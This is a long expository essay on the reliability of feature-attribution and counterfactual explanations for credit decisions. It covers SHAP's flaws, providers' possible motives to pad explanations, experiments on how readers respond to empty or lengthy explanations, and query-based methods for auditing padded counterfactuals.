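*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that gives zero only to features that contribute neither directly nor indirectly. The telephone would get some credit if having one helped people to earn more, but none if people with telephones merely happened to earn more. To calculate these values, the bank would have to know which of its features cause which.

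The refused applicant can't tell from a table whether a score measures how observing a feature changes the expected output or how the model used that feature. The provider should therefore state which kind of score it has calculated, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends. Even with that label, a conditional score for the telephone probably doesn't address her question.

### Credit for features that are irrelevant to the result

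Independent filling gives unused features a zero, but it can still credit features that are irrelevant to the case at hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show this with a model that has only two yes-or-no features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1 because x1 is 1, and x2 makes no difference. This makes x1 relevant and x2 irrelevant. All four combinations are equally likely, so the features are independent and both ways of filling give the same scores.

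The average output is 0.75. Knowing only x1 raises the expected output to 1, knowing only x2 raises it to 1.25, and knowing both makes it 1. If x1 comes first it adds 0.25, and if it comes second it subtracts 0.25, so its score is 0. If x2 comes first it adds 0.5, and if it comes second it adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. x2 therefore gets all the credit, even though x1 determines the output and x2 makes no difference to it.

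Marques-Silva and Huang give a similar example in *Explainability is Not a Game*, in which a model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one for every honors student. For other students, the number depends on their subject and on whether they come from an urban household. They compare two versions of the model that differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not honors students. In the first version, these students get 7 if they are urban and 4 if they aren't. In the second, they get 3 and 2. The SHAP scores for an urban honors student of science come out like this:

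| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Honors student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Her honors status guarantees her prediction in both versions, but its score goes from last to first because the model makes different predictions for people who are neither honors students nor scientists.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that for any number of features from four upwards, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva review further examples, including models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs.

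How common the problem is depends on how severe the mismatch is. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no model with four yes-or-no features for eight kinds of mismatch between a feature's score and its relevance. One kind occurred in over 99% of the models and another in only 1.9%. The most extreme kind, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, never occurred. A count over all possible models can't show how often the problem arises in the models that banks train.

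Someone defending SHAP could reply that it did its job, which is to explain why an output differs from an average that includes people whose x1 is 0. Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" whenever a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant one doesn't, which assumes that scores should measure relevance. But people who see a ranked list of features will usually assume the same, and the honors student wouldn't expect her feature ranking to depend on predictions for arts students.

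### Explaining a score is not explaining a decision

A decision adds a threshold, and with it another way for a large score to be idle. The small model that Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed, in which the feature with the largest SHAP value can never affect the decision, shows how this happens. Its three features can each be 0 or 1, and its score is

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

The system outputs yes if the score is at least 1. When features A1, A2 and A3 are all 1, their SHAP values are 6, 6 and 10. A3 adds points only when A1 or A2 is also 1, and either of those is enough for a yes without A3.

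One remedy is to run SHAP on the decision, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the idle feature no longer gets any credit. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that one still can't tell from these scores how to change the decision. In this model, one would have to remove both A1 and A2 to get a no. In another model, where the score is A1 × A2, removing either would be enough, but the SHAP scores for the decision are the same.

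The same thing happened with their real lending data. For the refused applicant who needed to change either the loan amount or the income, they let only those two features vary, and each got a score of 0.5. When they lowered the default risk the lender would accept by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have needed both changes, but the scores stayed at 0.5.

A provider who removes every zero from an attribution can also remove a feature that matters. In a third constructed model, A3 has a score of 0 for the decision, but changing A3 alone would reverse it. Revealing A3 sometimes turns a no into a yes and sometimes a yes into a no, depending on what is already known, and these effects average out to zero.

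#### Scores based on sufficient reasons

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace v. In their version, v(S) is 1 if the applicant's values for the features in S guarantee the result, and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In their two-feature model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. The refused applicant's income and debt get 0.5 each, while her years in the job and the telephone get 0. In the third model from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, all three features get 1/3, including the one that previously had a misleading zero.

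This removes irrelevant entries but also a lot of information. The new scores are never negative and don't depend on points, so the applicant can't see that her income lost her far more points than her debt did. They also share the ambiguity that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found. A1 and A2 still get 0.5 each in both of the models where they did before, although one model requires two changes and the other only one.

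The new scores can also be harder to compute. Some classes of model have a fast algorithm for ordinary SHAP scores but no known algorithm that is always fast for the new ones. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it checks only a sample of cases to see whether a set of values guarantees the result, so a necessary feature can look superfluous.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP with those from SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. When they ranked SHAP scores by absolute value, the average agreement was 0.84 on the small Iris dataset, 0.31 on the Adult income data and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given the Iris result. The two methods usually disagree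 about which features matter most, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with nuSHAP's scores.

### Features that are unrelated to the outcome

A model can also need a feature that is itself uninformative about the outcome being predicted. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, call such features "suppressors", because the model uses them to remove noise from other features. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

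Their simplest example has a feature X1 that equals the outcome Y minus a disturbance X2, where X2 is independent of Y. The best model adds X1 and X2, which recovers Y exactly. We can see how SHAP handles this with a sensor that should read 1 when a machine has a fault and 0 when it doesn't, but reads one unit too low on some days. Faults and low readings each occur on half of all days, independently. The model adds the size of the day's error back to the reading.

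On a day with both a fault and an error, the reading is 0, the error is 1 and the model correctly outputs 1. The average reading is 0 and the average error is 0.5. Independent filling therefore gives the reading a score of 0 and the error a score of 0.5, which is all the credit. An engineer could easily conclude that sensor errors are a sign of faults, though the two are unrelated. Conditional filling still gives the error credit, with 0.25 each for the error and the reading.

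Haufe and colleagues report that LIME and the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues also assign importance to suppressors. They add that the usual tests of explanations favor this, because those tests measure whether predictions get worse without the high-scoring features, and removing a suppressor does make them worse.

The model depends on the error, so including it in an explanation of the model is not padding. It becomes a problem when people read the list as information about the world. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject a good model because age is near the top. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about protected attributes such as gender, which may score high only because the model uses them to correct another feature.

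### Long lists

SHAP assigns a contribution to every feature, but its formula doesn't set how many to show, so the provider decides. By convention, charts sort features by the absolute size of their contributions, with the least important last. The provider could combine the smallest contributions in a single row for "all other features", which would keep the total correct.

Random variation in the scores could provide one cutoff for which rows to show. LIME and KernelSHAP, the most general version of SHAP, both work from random samples, so running them again on the same case gives slightly different scores. Patel measured how much the scores moved when only the random seed changed, to tell real effects from noise. A provider could do the same and cut every row whose score is smaller than this variation, since it may reflect only chance. This would still leave in features that have a real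 but irrelevant effect, like the refused applicant's years in the job.

### One factor under several names

A list also becomes longer when the data describe one factor in several columns. Suppose the bank replaces income with five columns for wages, overtime, bonuses, benefits and interest. The model gives each a weight of 2, and the applicant's shortfall of 8,000 is spread evenly among them. The −16 for income becomes five rows of −3.2, and the top row is now years in the job, at −4. Every row is correct, and the model uses all five columns, so independent filling doesn't help. But the applicant reads seven rows instead of three and could easily miss that her income mattered most.

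Routine data preparation has the same effect. Many models need each category as a separate yes-or-no column. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smoking question that becomes two columns, "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". An explanation may then attribute someone's low risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker. In the Adult income data that Patel used, this step turns 12 features into 106 columns, and a person's occupation alone would get 15 scores. Patel kept each feature whole in the explanations and dropped a column that repeated the level of education as a number.

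A reader who knows which rows belong together can solve the problem by adding up their scores. Those rows are easy to identify for smoking but harder when the features have unrelated names. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general requirement for duplicate features, such as height in inches and height in centimeters. As two features become equivalent, deleting one from the explanation should give the same result as deleting it from the data and recomputing the explanation. SHAP fails this requirement when it splits the credit between duplicates, because deleting one row leaves only part of the factor's score.

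### Changing how the data describe a feature

A provider can also change the apparent importance of a feature by describing it more coarsely. Hwang and colleagues took a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn over $50,000 and, without changing the model, replaced exact ages with age ranges before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place in the list. They then had a program choose the boundaries of the ranges to push age as far down the list as possible. At least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's decision.

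Race was even easier to hide. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another reduced the importance of race almost to zero, and about 98% of the explanations still matched the decision. This is the reverse of padding because it pushes an informative entry down the list, but the applicant ends up in a similar position, since less important features take its place. Earlier research also showed that a provider could alter a biased model so that attribution methods make it look harmless.

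Ordinary rounding may do much less damage than ranges chosen on purpose. Patel sorted ages in the Adult data into 3, 5 or 10 ranges and explained 120 people's predictions each time. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the ranges, the SHAP score for age changed by more than random variation would explain, even though the model's decision about them stayed the same.

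Patel also proves that running KernelSHAP on rounded ages gives exactly the same scores as explaining the original model for a person who has the rounded age, compared with a population whose ages are also rounded. One version rounded every age from 44 to 90 to 67. A bank using that version would send a 45-year-old applicant an accurate explanation of the decision about a 67-year-old.

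## Why a provider might pad and how readers respond

Much of the padding in counterfactuals and attributions comes from search shortcuts and routine data preparation, whether or not anyone wants it. But a provider might want padding because it earns more money or makes a decision look better founded than it was. Whether it earns more depends on what advertisers would pay. Whether it makes a decision look better founded depends on how people react to uninformative material, which many experiments have tested, though few used loan decisions.

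### Selling the space beside an explanation

Greene and colleagues described the commercial motive in detail. In the market they imagine, a bank decides on a loan application and chooses an explanation as it would without advertising, then sends the explanation to a platform with a few keywords that describe it. Advertisers bid for the keywords automatically, and the applicant sees the highest bidder's advertisement with the decision and explanation. The auction should take no more than a tenth of a second. Advertisers pay when someone clicks, and the platform passes part of the money to the bank. For comparison, Google's AdSense, which places advertisements on other companies' websites, passes on 68%.

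Explaining a refusal should earn more than explaining an approval, because someone who has just learned why she didn't get a loan probably wants to do something about it. Greene and colleagues therefore price refusals like the advertisements beside search results, and approvals like ordinary banners. In finance, 2.56% of people click on a search advertisement, and each click costs the advertiser $3.44 on average. For a banner, the figures are 0.52% and $0.86. At these rates, a refusal would bring in about 9 cents on average, and an approval less than half a cent.

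At those prices the market is tiny. Greene and colleagues estimate that 75.5 million US credit card applications a year would bring in about $1.6 million, shared among all the lenders and the platform.

Whether padding is profitable depends on how the platform lets advertisers choose their audience. Greene and colleagues suggest that advertisers could buy space beside loan explanations in general, in which case mentioning a telephone in the letter wouldn't change the price. Alternatively, advertisers could bid on the particular features in each explanation, which would give a lender a reason to mention the expensive ones. A platform could remove this incentive by offering only the first kind of targeting, but it would probably earn less, since Greene and colleagues expect advertisers to pay more for specific features.

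### The simulated gain from adding a telephone

Greene and colleagues estimated how much a lender could gain by training a model on the German credit data and using DiCE to explain its decisions about 330 test applicants, including those the model approved. They assumed that four features (property, housing, telephone and employment) would earn ten times the usual price per click, and that each explanation would earn only the price of its highest-priced feature. They scaled the results to 75.5 million applications.

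| Strategy | Revenue | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations as DiCE returns them | $4.477 million | |
| Search for explanations with expensive features first | $9.446 million | 2.1 times |
| Add telephone wherever it is missing | $11.218 million | 2.5 times |
| Refuse more applicants | $14.747 million | 3.3 times |
| Add telephone and refuse more applicants | $45.069 million | 10.1 times |

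Mentioning a telephone in every explanation raises revenue by 151%. Each refusal then earns 2.56% of $34.40, or 88 cents, and each approval earns 0.52% of $8.60, or 4.5 cents. Refusals bring in $8.261 million of the padded total and approvals $2.957 million. The paper doesn't include the number of applicants the model refused, but dividing these totals by the earnings per case and scaling back down gives 41 refused applicants and 289 approved ones.

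The revenue from each group follows the formula

revenue = N × click rate × base price × (1 + 9p)

where N is the number of people in the group and p is the share of explanations that contain at least one expensive feature. Working backwards from the unpadded revenue, 15 of the 41 refusals and 69 of the 289 approvals already had one. Padding raises both shares to 100%. All the extra money comes from the other 26 refusals and 220 approvals, because a second expensive feature earns nothing.

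The whole numbers also resolve an inconsistency in the paper. The higher click prices are for approved applicants in its table of assumptions but for refused applicants in its text. The totals fit the text, so the table's two price columns appear to be swapped.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that some features are worth ten times as much as others, which Greene and colleagues say the prices in Google's keyword tool roughly support. If expensive features earned k times the usual price, padding would multiply revenue by about

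k / (1 + 0.33(k − 1))

where 0.33 is the average of the two groups' original shares, weighted by what each group earns at ordinary prices. With k = 10 this gives 2.5. If expensive features earned only twice the usual price, the gain would be about 50%. However large k is, padding can't do much more than triple revenue, because about a third of the explanations, by value, were already expensive.

Padding earns only an extra 9 cents per application on average, about 50 cents for each refusal and 3 cents for each approval, before the platform takes its share. One phone call from a confused customer could easily cost a bank more than it gained from padding dozens of letters.

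A lender could also get about three quarters of the gain without adding anything, by favoring explanations that already contain expensive features. By the same calculation, this strategy put an expensive feature in the explanations for 39 of the 41 refusals. Some of those explanations may have contained unnecessary changes anyway, since DiCE often leaves them in. A ban on adding features by hand would still leave most of the incentive in place.

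The tenfold increase in the last row is the least believable figure. Greene and colleagues raised the model's threshold for approval from 0.5 to 0.8, and the totals imply that refusals rose from 41 to 218. Turning an approval into a padded refusal raises the advertising income from 4.5 cents to 88 cents, so the lender would give up a customer for 84 cents. Greene and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the lost lending profits, and suggest that the strategy might make sense when lenders earn almost nothing from good borrowers, which would happen with credit cards only in a very bad year.

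In their 2023 proposal, Greene and colleagues named no company that ran such a platform and said that explanations for consumers were still rare. The revenue motive is therefore a conjecture, with a simulation to show that it is coherent.

### Other reasons to pad

Goethals and colleagues list further reasons why a provider might manipulate explanations, and illustrate these reasons mostly with imagined scenarios. They mainly consider providers who choose among correct explanations, so applying their list to padding requires some inference.

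One motive is to hide a sensitive factor. A bank that prefers one demographic group could tell everyone else to double their income. Aïvodji and colleagues showed that this kind of concealment is technically easy, but not that lenders do it. Padding seems a poor way to hide a sensitive factor in a counterfactual, since most people would notice "and been a man" in a letter of any normal length. It's simpler to leave gender out, and DiCE even lets the provider specify which features an explanation may mention. A sensitive factor is easier to hide in a long attribution.

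Another motive is to put off applicants the provider doesn't want. In a scenario from Goethals and colleagues, people in the favored group receive short explanations they can act on, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, while others are told they would need a far higher income or a different age. The model itself could treat both groups equally. Adding needless changes would have much the same effect, because each extra condition makes reapplying look less worthwhile. This is also conjecture, but if a provider did this, its records would show more unnecessary changes in one group's letters than in the other's.

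Providers could also use explanations to steer people towards their own products. Goethals and colleagues imagine a healthcare provider that favors explanations pointing to expensive treatments. A bank that sells debt-consolidation loans could add "and paid off 4,000 of debt" to a letter that only needed to mention income. A company might also want to spread the blame for a mistake, as in their example of a self-driving car manufacturer that attributes an accident to outside circumstances. A long list of contributing factors could spread the blame even if every factor on it were true.

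Finally, a provider might pad to look thorough. Greene and colleagues cite user studies in which adding explanations to automated decisions raised people's trust and sense of fairness. If any explanation helps, a provider could reasonably guess that a longer one helps more.

The documented behavior is more ordinary than any of these. Greene and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of data scientists, when explanations conflicted, either picked a favorite or didn't know how to choose. People who work that way will let padding through even if they have no motive to. There is also evidence that advertisers buy space beside information on subjects they have a stake in. Investigators found that companies connected with fossil fuels had paid for about a fifth of the ads on Google results for climate-related searches. But this doesn't show that anyone changed the information to attract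 advertisers.

### Reputation as a restraint

Greene and colleagues expect reputation to limit how far a provider can go, because customers who receive poor explanations will trust the provider less. They note that advertising platforms already score advertisements for quality and relevance, and suggest that an explanation platform would need similar controls.

For this to work, customers have to notice the padding, which is unusually hard. Suppose the refused applicant raises her income by 5,000, buys a telephone, applies again and gets the loan. She will think the advice was excellent, and she may recommend the bank to her friends. The people who gave up because the list was too long will never find out that a shorter one would have been enough.

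Concern for reputation probably deters providers from making absurd additions. A bank that asks every applicant to get a telephone will eventually attract ridicule, particularly if applicants compare letters. This concern does much less to deter additions that sound sensible, such as more savings or a longer time at the same address.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Apart from advertising, a provider has little reason to add empty material unless it influences readers. An old experiment suggests that it sometimes does. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts how Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the favor was small, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when given a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93% agreed when given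 an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

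| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are so small that the results are only suggestive. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 0 and 4 about 9% of the time, by an exact test. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the user would get the best result by following the recommendation, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise and ignored the "because".

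Other experiments found the opposite. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or didn't. People who saw explanations that didn't make sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow it than people given no explanation.

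The tasks may explain some of the difference. People can see when an explanation highlights the wrong part of a picture, and they have their own opinions about Eurovision songs, but few of Eiband and colleagues' participants could have checked a calorie calculation. Like the app users, a loan applicant can't see the model, but she has far more at stake than someone choosing what to eat. Eiband and colleagues suggest testing the effect on high-risk decisions.

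### Longer answers and greater confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their second experiment, 179 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were difficult multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or trivia. Some answers came with a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

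People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, with a Bayes factor above 100.

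The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations didn't convey.

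This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a provider who wants customers to accept decisions. But the long explanations contained more argument rather than removable padding, and some of that argument may have been persuasive for ordinary reasons. In one published example, a long explanation begins with a statement that the model isn't completely sure and ends with confirmation that its answer is right. A reader who becomes more confident after reading it is responding to its content as well as its length.

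The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to tell readers how much to rely on an answer. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model was likely to get wrong. In those cases, people's confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved readers' judgment more than lengthening the explanation did.

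### Jargon helps poor explanations

A provider whose explanation is already good may gain nothing by adding to it. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when technical terms make an explanation more satisfying. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. A circular explanation, which restates the fact, was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

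They tested three levels of quality on separate groups of over 700 people each. The table shows how much the ratings changed when they added jargon to the text:

| Original explanation | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.55 |

Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations, the worst kind, by 0.68, a little over a third of a standard deviation. The change of −0.10 in their comprehensibility was indistinguishable from zero. Jargon made the two better kinds of explanation harder to follow, with no detectable change in satisfaction.

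Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that unfamiliar terms fill it. In support of this, people rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also had this effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms.

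This suggests that padding would benefit providers whose explanations have obvious gaps. "We refused the loan because your application did not meet our criteria" is circular, and a few mentions of risk bands and scoring factors might well make it more satisfying. "Had you earned 5,000 more, we would have approved the loan" has no obvious gap, so adding a technical-sounding condition should make it less clear without making it more satisfying. However, the experiments used scientific facts that didn't affect the reader, and somebody who has just been refused a loan may be harder to satisfy.

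The effect shrinks when people have to use the explanation. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to write their own explanation after reading a circular one. Satisfaction with the jargon-filled version then fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain version rose slightly. Trying to answer a follow-up question also reduced the effect. An applicant who tries to tell a friend why she needs a telephone may similarly realize that the bank never gave a reason.

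### Irrelevant facts beside important ones

Padding might also change how much weight people give to the rest of an explanation. Psychologists call it the "dilution effect" when irrelevant information makes relevant information less influential. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, studied it in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. People who heard about both the severe and the trivial side effects of a drug thought it was less risky than people who heard only about the severe ones.

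Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes how US regulations meant to protect people led drug advertisements to mention strokes and thoughts of suicide alongside dry mouth and headaches. The extra information was true, but it misled people on a large scale. Similarly, if a rule required every factor in a credit decision to be listed, people might find gender less alarming among twenty harmless factors than on its own.

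*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) makes that a little more plausible. It reports that people judged both good and bad actors less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details, and that the effect was more robust for the bad ones. A lender that had acted badly would presumably welcome this, but none of the experiments involved lenders or lists of features.

The evidence for dilution in general is mixed. Scientific American illustrates the effect with a student called Tom, whose study habits seem to matter less once the reader also learns about his grandparents and his casual games of pool. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) used a similar task. They asked 796 people to predict students' grades, either from relevant information alone or with irrelevant information added, and the effect didn't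 appear. They had registered the study plan in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

Researchers also disagree about what causes dilution. A common explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them up, so a weak item reduces the effect of a strong one. Noguchi, Tripp and Stewart found dilution in judgments about simple visual stimuli, but concluded that it didn't come from combining the evidence inaccurately. Without an agreed mechanism, predicting how a long list of features would affect a loan applicant is risky. The drug experiments are the closest match because they also concern a list of true items that differ in importance.

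### When more explanation lowers trust

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations that contained true but superfluous material, and the result should worry anyone who pads to look thorough. BDI agents are programs that choose their actions from explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so they can list the factors behind each choice. A full explanation gives every factor, while a contrastive one explains only why the agent did one thing and not another.

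In Winikoff's illustration, a robot fetching coffee takes its own staff card. A full explanation has six factors, including that the robot wants coffee from the kitchen and that a colleague, Ann, isn't in her office. Two of the factors are enough to explain why it took its own card and not someone else's. It has a card, and it prefers to use its own. The other four are accurate but irrelevant to that question.

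In the experiment, 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

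Winikoff speculates that the full explanations were too long or too complex, but some of the other results count against this. People who read full explanations were no more likely to complain about the level of detail than people who read contrastive ones, and they rated the quality about the same. When participants later compared both versions side by side, they preferred the full explanation in exactly the two scenarios where it had lowered confidence. Perhaps the additional factors gave people more to disagree with. Asking customers which explanation they like best wouldn't have revealed the problem.

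Winikoff's results don't necessarily contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues. People who can't judge an answer may take a long explanation as a sign that someone has thought about it, while people who know how to make pancakes can evaluate each reason and find some of them weak. Cruz and Lombrozo's results would fit this too, since their readers were impressed by terms they couldn't check. If this is right, padding would work best on the people least able to detect it. But it is only a guess, because no single experiment varied both the length of an explanation and the readers' ability to assess it.

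### What readers infer from an extra change

Trust and satisfaction matter to the provider, but for the applicant it matters whether the longer letter would lead her to conclude that she needs a telephone. People tend to read more into explanations than they contain. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four kinds of explanation and asked them to judge statements about each, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which it left open. People often thought the explanation had settled the open ones, and those who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't tell.

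One such mistake is to treat a counterfactual as evidence of which features matter most to the model. Someone who reads the telephone letter this way would wrongly conclude that telephones are important to the bank. Counterfactuals were less misleading than lists of feature importance in this study, but also harder to understand.

A second, better explanation may not correct a reader whom the first one misled. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know, they often made up a plausible account of how it worked and drew the answer from that. Giving them further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct them. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot show before offering another.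 In an online study with 316 people, this version significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions.

If a bank has sent a padded letter, sending the short one as well may therefore not be enough. An applicant who receives both could easily take them as two separate routes to approval, or assume that the longer one is more complete. A sentence stating that the telephone makes no difference would help her more.

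None of these experiments compared how people react to a counterfactual containing a needless change with how they react to the irreducible version. A simple experiment would tell half the participants that they needed 5,000 more in income, and the other half that they needed 5,000 more and a telephone. The researchers would then ask participants which changes were necessary, what they would do next, and whether they would apply again. They should also test a more believable addition, since people who would dismiss the telephone might spend a year meeting a needless condition that seemed plausible.

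## Detecting padding by querying the model

An applicant can't tell from the bank's letter whether she needs the telephone as well as the raise. An auditor with query access can submit inputs to the model and see its decisions, so he can resubmit her application with the raise but no telephone and check whether it is approved. A few such queries are often enough to show whether a counterfactual explanation is padded. Sufficient reasons and feature attributions are harder to check because they depend on the model's outputs for many other inputs.

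### Auditing a counterfactual explanation

Suppose the letter reports k changes. The auditor can work in three steps:

1. **Validity.** Submit the original application, which the model should refuse, and then the application with all k changes, which it should approve.
2. **Single-reversion test.** Undo each change on its own while keeping the other k − 1. This takes k queries.
3. **Full-subset test.** Submit every combination that includes some of the changes but not all of them. There are 2^k − 2 of these, and step 2 has already covered k of them.

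| Reported changes | Single-reversion test | Full-subset test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,574 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,822 |

At a thousand queries per second, testing every subset of the changes takes about a second for ten changes, 17 minutes for twenty and 12 days for thirty.

If step 1 fails, the explanation is false and the auditor can stop. Any approval in step 2 proves padding, whatever the model, and identifies a change that the applicant could skip if she made all the others. If every query in step 2 leads to a refusal, the explanation is irreducible if it has at most two changes or the model simply adds up the features' contributions. In other cases the auditor needs step 3, because dropping one needless change can lead to a refusal even when dropping several together leads to an approval, as with the two addresses.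 An approval in step 3 also proves padding. If every combination leads to a refusal, the explanation is irreducible at the reported values.

Step 2 always catches the simplest kind of padding, a single needless change added to a valid explanation, because undoing that change restores the original explanation, which still produces an approval. To pass the test, a provider would have to find at least two extra changes such that undoing any one of them alone produces a rejection.

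If step 3 takes too many queries, an auditor can start with the smallest combinations. Testing each change alone and every pair takes 55 queries for ten changes and 210 for twenty. This detects any padded letter that contains a working explanation of one or two changes, however much the provider added.

### Removing the needless changes

The auditor may also want to know which changes the letter should have listed. The obvious method is greedy removal, in which the auditor undoes each change in turn and leaves it undone if the model still approves. One pass may not be enough. Suppose the bank writes, "Had you earned 5,000 more, owed 3,000 less and just started a new job, we would have approved the loan." Under its model (2 × income − debt + years in current job, with a threshold of 60), these changes give a score of 70 − 9 + 0 = 61.

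The auditor first undoes the debt change. The score falls to 58, so she keeps that change. Undoing the job change raises the score to 63, so she drops it. Undoing the raise lowers the score to 53, so she keeps it. This leaves the raise and the debt change, but the raise alone would have been enough. The debt change was necessary only while the new job was lowering the score by two points, so a second pass removes it.

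In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) identify monotonicity as the property that makes greedy removal reliable. Monotonicity means that adding an element to a set never makes the set stop working. Sufficient reasons have this property, but counterfactuals with fixed new values lack it whenever one reported change counts against the applicant or cancels another.

Repeating the passes takes at most 55 queries for ten changes and always produces a set that meets the single-reversion test. In an additive model, that set is irreducible. In other models, it may still contain unnecessary changes that can be removed only together, and only the full-subset test can rule this out.

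If the new values can be chosen freely, monotonicity always holds, because an extra feature can keep its old value. But the auditor then has to determine whether some choice of new values would work, and one query isn't enough to do that.

### Testing for overshoot

An explanation can pass all three steps and still recommend a larger change than necessary. To test for this overshoot, the auditor moves one value back towards the original, keeps the others as reported, and checks whether the model still approves. A single approval proves overshoot, whatever the model.

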